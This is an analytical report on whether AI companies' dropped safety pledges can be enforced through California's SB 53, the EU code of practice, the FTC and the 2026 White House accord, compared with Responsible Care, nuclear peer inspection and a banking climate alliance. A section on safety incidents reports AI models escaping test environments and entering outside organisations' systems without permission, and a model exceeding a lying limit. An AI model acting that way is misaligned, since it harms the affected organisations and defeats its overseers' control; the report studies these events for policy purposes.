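A prosecutor would have to establish which model users had received, whether the improvement was material and what testing Google had done. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI that month of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied the accusation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though an undisclosed investigation could be under way.

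Even the maximum fine would be small for these companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken the law might cost it more than the fine, particularly if business customers or insurers took notice.

### The European code of practice

Dropped pledges cannot have caused the EU's AI Act, because negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, before companies had abandoned any of the six pledges. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, began to apply in August 2025. Companies can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. However, the drafters finished this code after companies had abandoned five of the pledges.

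The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria in its own framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, so even after Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, it still had a European commitment not to proceed with a model if it found the risks unacceptable.

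A company can loosen its own criteria, but it must document the change for the AI Office, which can reject the explanation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand safety measures, restrict a model or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine in its first four months with these powers.

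| Arrangement | May a company weaken its safety framework? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, but it must explain the change to a regulator that can object | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
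| White House accord | Yes; the accord does not require a framework | None |

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation. Neither company had promised to sign, so neither broke a pledge. The Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. Both companies still have to obey the AI Act, so officials had less reason to bargain with them, as when Twitter left the disinformation code.

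xAI finally published its overdue safety framework in August 2025, the month the European duties began. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that lets voluntary deadlines pass may take a legal one more seriously.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC has used this power for more than two decades against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

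One of these cases was against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had told customers it would not share their personal information without consent, but it rented the information to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that the original promise had been deceptive and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

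An AI safety pledge fits this pattern less easily. Gateway's customers relied on its promise when they handed over something they could not take back, whereas someone who subscribed to Claude because of Anthropic's promise to pause could cancel when the company withdrew it. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, few of whom have heard of safety frameworks. A promise about future conduct is not deceptive just because a company later changes its mind, but it could be if the company never meant to keep it.

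xAI's limit on how often a model may lie might be a stronger case. The company released a model that exceeded the limit only a week after publishing it, so its current policy seemed to conflict with its current conduct. A case would depend partly on whether an ordinary customer would have understood that the limit did not cover coding models, as xAI maintained.

The FTC's ability to demand documents would be its most useful power in a case about OpenAI's promise of computing resources. The company's records should show how many chips the team received, which outsiders cannot establish. But the FTC would still need to connect the promise to consumers, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. It typically obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.

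The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

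No public information about the investigation mentions a dropped pledge. A request for documents about safeguards could cover the companies' old promises, but it would also be a normal step after a security incident. A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found a violation, and the agency had not publicly accused either company of one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that developers of the most advanced models should set up:

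1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

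The accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but the companies committed to the measures regardless.

Four of the accord's six signatories had dropped the pledges in the earlier table, and a fifth, Meta, had weakened its promise to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The White House still accepted their word again. Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself and praised its "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

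The calculation about when officials should wait helps explain this. Trump had promised that day not to "stifle" a technology he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. An official who thinks a law would stifle such an important technology would choose one only if voluntary pledges seemed very unlikely to succeed.

The accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no way to check what companies did. It also gained deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a looser commitment that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet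 by the same day.

Outsiders should find it fairly easy to see whether a company has announced an auditor by December 31, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has done anything useful. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a company's controls and then gives a favourable report on them. A narrow audit could also leave out the most serious risks, and customers might take a good report as approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells audits that would meet the stricter standards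 she wants, but the gap she identifies is real.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary rules as a temporary measure but warns that treating them as permanent could lead to a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

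The accord's defenders disagreed about what it had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". The best practical argument for the accord is probably speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, while Congress had not passed a comparable requirement.

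### Outside assessors and what they may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

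In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the company can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

The first results from Anthropic show how these rights work. METR reported in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had let an outsider publicly contradict its account of its risks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they could not see.

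An assessor with this much access could notice that a company was quietly ignoring a promise, which was not reliably possible with the telephone survey of chemical plants or the scoring of the 2023 commitments. But the assessor could not stop a company from openly changing its promise, as Anthropic did in February. Companies also grant this access voluntarily, whereas bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

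### A Senate bill and one objection

On the day of the accord, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. The outcome is very weak evidence of how much support the bill had, since it would have failed even if the other 99 senators had favoured it.

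Other proposals had broader backing but also stalled. Two weeks earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September, it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

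Not all companies opposed a federal law. In June, OpenAI proposed one that would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules, which it called "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026). If such a law copied SB 53, every large developer would have to follow its own framework but could still weaken that framework. A single national standard could also spare companies from stricter state rules, so companies that support a federal law do not necessarily want tighter control.

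### The risk of being sued for cooperating

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it could not rely on its rivals to pause too. An agreement among companies would address that, but it could violate competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

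American competition law generally lets a company decide on its own to make less of a product, but rivals who agree to do so can be liable. The subscribers would therefore have to prove that the companies agreed, and similar public opinions from their leaders are not normally enough proof. Even a weak case could make lawyers wary of joint pledges with exact limits and dates, which are the easiest for outsiders to check.

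Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. The accord encourages its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, but it does not protect them from lawsuits over what they agree.

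### Safety incidents, new capabilities and the elections

Governments became much more active in autumn 2026, after a series of safety incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the environment meant to contain them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

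The accord asks companies to prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. It does not ask them to restore a promise to pause or to give notice before weakening a framework. The FTC's reported interest in safety incidents also suggests that the government is focused more on incidents than on dropped pledges. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to those incidents.

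Anthropic's withdrawal is the best-known case of an AI company abandoning a voluntary pledge. Less than four weeks later, on 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for Congress. Gallagher notes that they called for overriding state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks or independent checks. The White House had its own reasons for wanting to override state laws, but the withdrawal evidently did not change its mind.

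British ministers likewise responded to phone hacking in 2011 but not to a publisher's exit from the press complaints body. Dropped AI pledges could still have influenced officials indirectly. Officials who already doubted the companies' promises may have taken the hacking incidents more seriously, and critics could cite the dropped pledges to argue against relying on new ones. The public record does not show how often this happened.

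Officials also had reason to worry about what the newest models could do. At the December meeting, the White House and the companies discussed AI discoveries that might affect cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and payments. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". A promise that seemed adequate for a weaker model may look inadequate for one that can find flaws in encryption, so more capable models can increase demand for rules even if companies keep their promises.

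In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that candidates in both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It did not list dropped safety pledges among the main issues. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the publication Transformer, concluded that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done poorly. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

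## Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The AI companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors. The American chemical industry similarly added outside audits to Responsible Care in 2005, after about 15 years in which members mostly judged their own progress. Researchers have compared members' pollution and accidents with those of other chemical companies before and after the change. Their results suggest that self-assessment did little to reduce pollution, but offer only weak evidence that the audits did any better.

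### The rules before the audits

Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours. The codes could require very little. For example, King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

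Chief executives signed their companies' yearly self-assessments. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them" and had never expelled a member for ignoring the programme.

From 1996 the board's Responsible Care committee received the names of lagging members, and directors and staff privately urged those companies to do more. Nash reports that some of them apparently resigned rather than improve. The association itself had expelled nobody.

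In the mid-1990s the association also introduced an optional review. A consultant led a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

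Australia's version had the same weakness. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found that the Australian association followed up companies that failed to return their self-assessments but did not check whether the answers were accurate. He compared this to letting companies grade their own exam papers.

### Members' pollution from 1987 to 1996

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. About a tenth of the companies were members of Responsible Care, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

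Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated a war gas like a food colouring, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A plant's total was:

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released. The weight *w* is 1 divided by the spill size, in pounds, that legally requires an emergency response. That size is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 2 + 2 = 4.

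King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of each size would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry. They scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level, and averaged the scores of each company's plants.

Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. This makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and to pollute more than other companies in the same branch.

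After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is uncertain. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so there was little data for this method to use. Neither method showed that members improved faster.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it. If so, it reduced the pressure on members to improve.

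Careful reporting might also explain part of the result. If members recorded their emissions more thoroughly than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

### Separating the programme from the companies that joined

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it hard to measure what membership does. A company with old, dirty plants might join because it needs help. Its pollution could then fall slowly even if the programme was useful.

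In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for instrumental variables, which here means influences on a company's decision to join Responsible Care that would not directly affect the plant they were studying. They give the example of Dow facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining would then cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would enter the programme too, although nothing else about that plant had changed.

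The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the programme would look better than it was, so the spread could not explain an unfavourable result.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in general were reducing their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel three to four years of those reductions.

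The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect in most of their calculations and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in several others. Those increases were in air pollution relative to the number of employees, a rough substitute for output. They did not find in either version that membership reduced pollution on average, which agrees with King and Lenox's conclusion.

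Membership did seem to reduce accidents. The same two researchers estimated that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. These figures also cover 1988 to 2001, before the audits became compulsory.

The difference may exist because explosions make the news and can lower other chemical companies' share prices, while few people notice routine chemical releases. Members who joined to protect the industry's reputation may have worked hardest to prevent the failures that outsiders would see.

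### Why heavy polluters join

A programme that doesn't check its members tends to attract companies that want a better reputation without the effort, and those with the most to hide can gain the most from joining. This problem is called adverse selection.

As an invented example, suppose that membership is worth $3 million a year to a heavy polluter, because it deflects criticism, and $1 million to a cleaner company. Dues are $0.5 million. Following the codes properly would cost the polluter $5 million and the cleaner company $0.2 million.

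If nobody checks whether members comply, the polluter can join, pay its dues, do nothing else and gain $2.5 million. If the association can make every member comply, the polluter would lose $2.5 million by joining, so it stays out. The cleaner company still gains $0.3 million and joins.

A related problem, moral hazard, arises after companies join. Once membership reduces the pressure on them, they have less reason to spend money on improvements. King and Lenox's finding that members were dirtier when the programme began suggests adverse selection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimate is closer to a measure of moral hazard, because they tried to control for differences between companies that joined and those that did not.

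### Four programmes and the threat of expulsion

Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other programmes run by American trade associations. The table shows how the four worked in about 2000, according to Nash.

| Programme | Members | Who checked | Strongest penalty in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturers | The company itself; outside review optional | Naming laggards to other members |
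| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distributors | A third-party auditor, every three years | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper companies | The company itself; outside review optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textile manufacturers | The company itself | Pressure from other members |

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises results from more than 4,000 companies. Heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members in the past.

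Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation, and four programmes are too few to prove it. The programmes also differed in other ways. For instance, textile companies could belong to their association without joining its environmental programme, but chemical manufacturers could not.

The invented polluter can help to show when expulsion would work. Let *p* be the chance that the association catches and expels it in a given year. If expulsion only costs it the benefits of membership, its expected gain in millions of dollars is:

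3 × (1 − *p*) − 0.5

Joining remains worthwhile unless *p* is above 83 per cent. If the association also publishes the company's name, and the bad publicity costs the company $10 million, the expected gain becomes 2.5 − 13*p*, and joining stops being worthwhile once *p* is above 19 per cent. A small chance of being expelled publicly can therefore deter a company that would ignore a much larger chance of being expelled quietly.

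The chemical distributors' association expelled companies without naming them, but its members also had a commercial reason to comply, because Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the distributors they used. A distributor that failed the check could lose the manufacturer's business. Nash thinks that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their suppliers and distributors. All 16 chemical manufacturers in one set of interviews had become stricter with distributors, although some said the programme had changed little inside their own plants.

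### The switch to compulsory audits

King and Lenox's study helped to change Responsible Care. King, who taught at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, wrote in the school's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry responded constructively after some initial resistance, replacing the programme's leaders, introducing third-party checks and designing a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. According to a federal government report he cites, the research played a direct role in the reform. In October 2002 the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that the association was taking the study and other criticism seriously.

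The industry had other reasons. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, so the programme added little to what companies already had to do. Outsiders were losing interest, and some members had begun to distance themselves from it.

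The association announced the new system in 2002 and launched the audits in 2005. Every member had to complete them by the end of 2007 and repeat them every three years. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. They check that the company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals, measuring progress and correcting problems.

The auditors do not require a particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting company can pass if it manages its pollution in the approved way. The White House accord on AI could allow a similar result, because it calls for auditors to assess a company's controls but sets no limit on the risk its models can pose.

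### Results after the audits

Vidovic and her colleagues compared how emissions changed at members' plants after 2005 with how they changed at other chemical plants. In their 2013 draft, the answer depended on whether they measured the change in pounds or as a percentage. An example with invented figures shows why:

| | Before (tonnes) | After (tonnes) | Fall (tonnes) | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
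| Members' plants | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Other plants | 50 | 35 | 15 | 30 |

Responsible Care members and non-members cut their pollution by the same proportion, so the outside audits probably added nothing. Members cut twice as many tonnes only because they started with twice as much pollution.

The real figures had a similar pattern. In a simple comparison, the gap between the average member's plant and the average plant outside the programme narrowed by 58,000 pounds a year after the audits began, but the percentage decline was no different between the two groups.

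The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically significant average effect of the audits on emissions, and the result held up under several methods.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found that the audits did not measurably reduce accidents either. Membership may already have reduced accidents before 2005, leaving less for the audits to improve.

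The audits may still have had some effect. In the 2013 draft, members' emissions began to fall relative to other plants' in 2009 and 2010, the last two years of the data. The benefits may have taken time to appear, although the recession could also have affected the two groups differently. Because the draft excluded plants that joined or left the programme, it could not test whether audits drove polluters away or discouraged them from joining, which is how audits should reduce adverse selection.

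Similar audits may have worked better elsewhere. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut their pollution more than other plants. Companies usually choose to seek that certificate, but members of Responsible Care had to accept audits to stay in their trade association, so some may have done only enough to pass.

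King was more hopeful. He and two colleagues reported in 2005 that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the compulsory audits began that year, so they could not have measured the audits' effects.

### Inspections with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO teams, which include staff from other power companies, inspect each plant and report to the chief executive of the company that runs it. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees calls INPO a surprising success for self-regulation.

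INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it can share them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet" because operators knew it could act if they ignored their colleagues.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been seen asleep in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). INPO had existed for more than seven years by then, but its inspections had not ended the problem.

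The shutdown did not immediately change how the company was run. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reports that INPO visited in October and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to make senior managers accountable. The group's *Peach Bottom chronology* quotes a letter from the following January in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the power company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low" and that staff performance would not improve until the chairman himself acted.

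The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The company said it had made radical changes, and NRC staff agreed that it had dealt with the causes of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Pate's letter put responsibility on one named person, which no Responsible Care self-assessment did. But he wrote it when the plant was closed and could not reopen without the NRC's permission. The chairman might have ignored the same letter if the reactors had been running. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for combining peer inspection with a regulator than for peer inspection alone.

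That combination depends on what the regulator is willing to do. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the NRC responded much more mildly when people were again found sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom in 2007.

Nuclear operators also found it easier to cooperate. King and Lenox note that there were fewer of them than chemical companies, and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company had little to lose by letting another company's engineers inspect its control room. AI companies compete directly for customers and researchers, so they would have more reason to keep a rival's staff out.

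### Public opinion of the chemical industry

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to industry figures that King and Lenox cite. In a 1990 poll that Gunningham describes, only the tobacco industry had a lower rating. More than 60 per cent of respondents considered the chemical industry very harmful to the environment.

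The chemical industry was in much the same position 36 years later. In 2026, Laughlin ranked 198 brand categories by how much Americans distrusted the brands they had heard of. Tobacco came first with an average of 32.2 per cent, chemicals second with 29.2, and AI tenth with 25.5.

These two rankings do not prove that opinion stayed the same. The 1990 poll measured views of whole industries, while the 2026 figure averages views of individual brands. No published series of polls seems to connect the two, so opinion could have improved and then worsened again. But there is no good evidence of a lasting recovery, despite more than three decades of Responsible Care and about two of compulsory audits.

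The audits probably had little chance of changing public opinion, because people who had never heard of Responsible Care were unlikely to notice that it had hired auditors.

### Why the programme lasted

More than 150 companies took part in the American programme in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. The programme had continued despite evidence that its members polluted more than other companies and a lack of evidence that the public trusted them more.

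Responsible Care's weak rules help explain both its poor early results and its survival. A company could do very little and remain a member, so it had no need to leave. Leaving would also have meant giving up membership of the trade association, which lobbied for its members and provided other services. A company could therefore have a good reason to stay even if it thought the programme achieved nothing.

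Members also received some favourable treatment from officials. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer planned inspections, meaning those not prompted by an accident or complaint, of members than of non-members. The difference was too small to reduce members' overall chance of an inspection, but it resembles the reward the Environmental Protection Agency gave to companies in its 33/50 programme.

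However, companies may have joined mainly to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than for benefits that go only to members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* tested both explanations using ten years of data on the chemical industry, and the evidence fitted the first better. Investors' calmer reaction to members' accidents after 1990 was an industry-wide benefit, because it protected companies that had never joined.

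The audits made membership more demanding, but customers gave companies a reason to accept them. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates. The chemical association later offered one audit that covered both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, so a company could use it to satisfy both its customers and its trade association.

The programme also depended more on some members than on others. In Australia, an association of mostly small chemical companies withdrew in the early 1990s, complaining about the cost and the risk of having to reveal commercial secrets. The larger companies carried on without them. Lenox thinks the American programme could also manage without small companies, but would probably have collapsed if leading members such as Dow and DuPont had left.

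## Certification schemes and climate alliances after members left

Dow and DuPont stayed in Responsible Care, so nobody knows whether the programme could have continued without them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate programme for banks, lost its largest American members and closed nine months later. Other programmes have continued after losing a famous supporter or expelling thousands of members.

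### What counts as survival

A programme survives a defection if, two years later, it is still operating, it still has most of its members, and buyers or governments still rely on it, for instance by asking suppliers for its label. The last condition matters because a programme can keep its members long after outsiders have stopped paying attention to it.

A programme can survive in this sense without doing any good. Its survival is also weak evidence about the general public's trust, because the only outsiders this definition covers are buyers and governments.

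### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investment close to zero by 2050. By October 2024 it had 144 members with 41 per cent of the world's banking assets (Iyer and Tan, 2025, *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency for banks*). Earlier that year the members had voted to tighten their rules so that their targets would have to cover the shares and bonds they helped clients sell, as well as loans, according to UNEP FI (2024), the UN finance body that convened the alliance.

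Six large American banks, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, left the alliance between December 2024 and early January 2025. Canada's six largest banks followed before the end of January, ESG Dive (2025) reports. By early April, Macquarie of Australia and five Japanese banks had also left. These departures, about 18 in all, amounted to one member in eight, but Iyer and Tan calculate that the banks had held almost 39 per cent of the alliance's assets.

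The remaining members responded by loosening the rules. The old guidelines made targets compulsory by saying that banks "shall" set them, while the version adopted in April 2025 only recommended them. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* adds that the target limit for global warming changed from 1.5°C to "well below" 2°C, with 1.5°C as something to strive for. Banks previously had to comply or explain why not, according to Leasing Life, and the new version also dropped the requirement on shares and bonds.

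The alliance's chair said that 90 per cent of members supported the changes, which he hoped would attract more banks. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable finance, left the same day, calling the new rules "watered down". The looser rules also failed to keep more reluctant members, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS, which left that summer. Earlier attempts to adapt the rules to large banks had not kept those banks in the alliance either, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*.

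On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether (UNEP FI, 2025). Members voted to close the alliance, and it stopped operating on 3 October (Jessop, 2025). Its guidance stayed online for any bank to use, but the new edition no longer mentioned the alliance.

The alliance failed the first test within ten months of the first exits. In April it would still have passed the second test, because more than 120 banks remained. The collapse was hard to foresee from the number of members because the few banks that had left were so large.

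### Politics and profit

American Republicans had been attacking climate alliances for two years. Banks sell credit, so under antitrust law a joint promise to lend less to oil companies can look like a cartel. A congressional committee called several of these groups cartels. In November 2024, 11 state attorneys general sued BlackRock and two other asset managers, alleging that the firms had used such groups to restrict the supply of coal, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero Carbon* (2025).

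Levy and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that politics only hastened a decision the banks had business reasons to make. They interviewed more than 80 people at financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. Most banks had joined climate alliances because of pressure from peers, investors, activists and regulators, and few because they feared losses from climate change. Fossil fuels became more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine. When European banks cut their lending to oil and gas companies, rivals and private lenders took the business.

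Managers told Levy and Kaplan that membership was turning from an asset into a liability, because activists accused members of hypocrisy when they kept lending to oil companies. This resembles the experiments in which people judged hypocrites more harshly than wrongdoers who had said nothing. A bank could end the charge of hypocrisy by cutting its lending or, at less cost, by withdrawing its promise.

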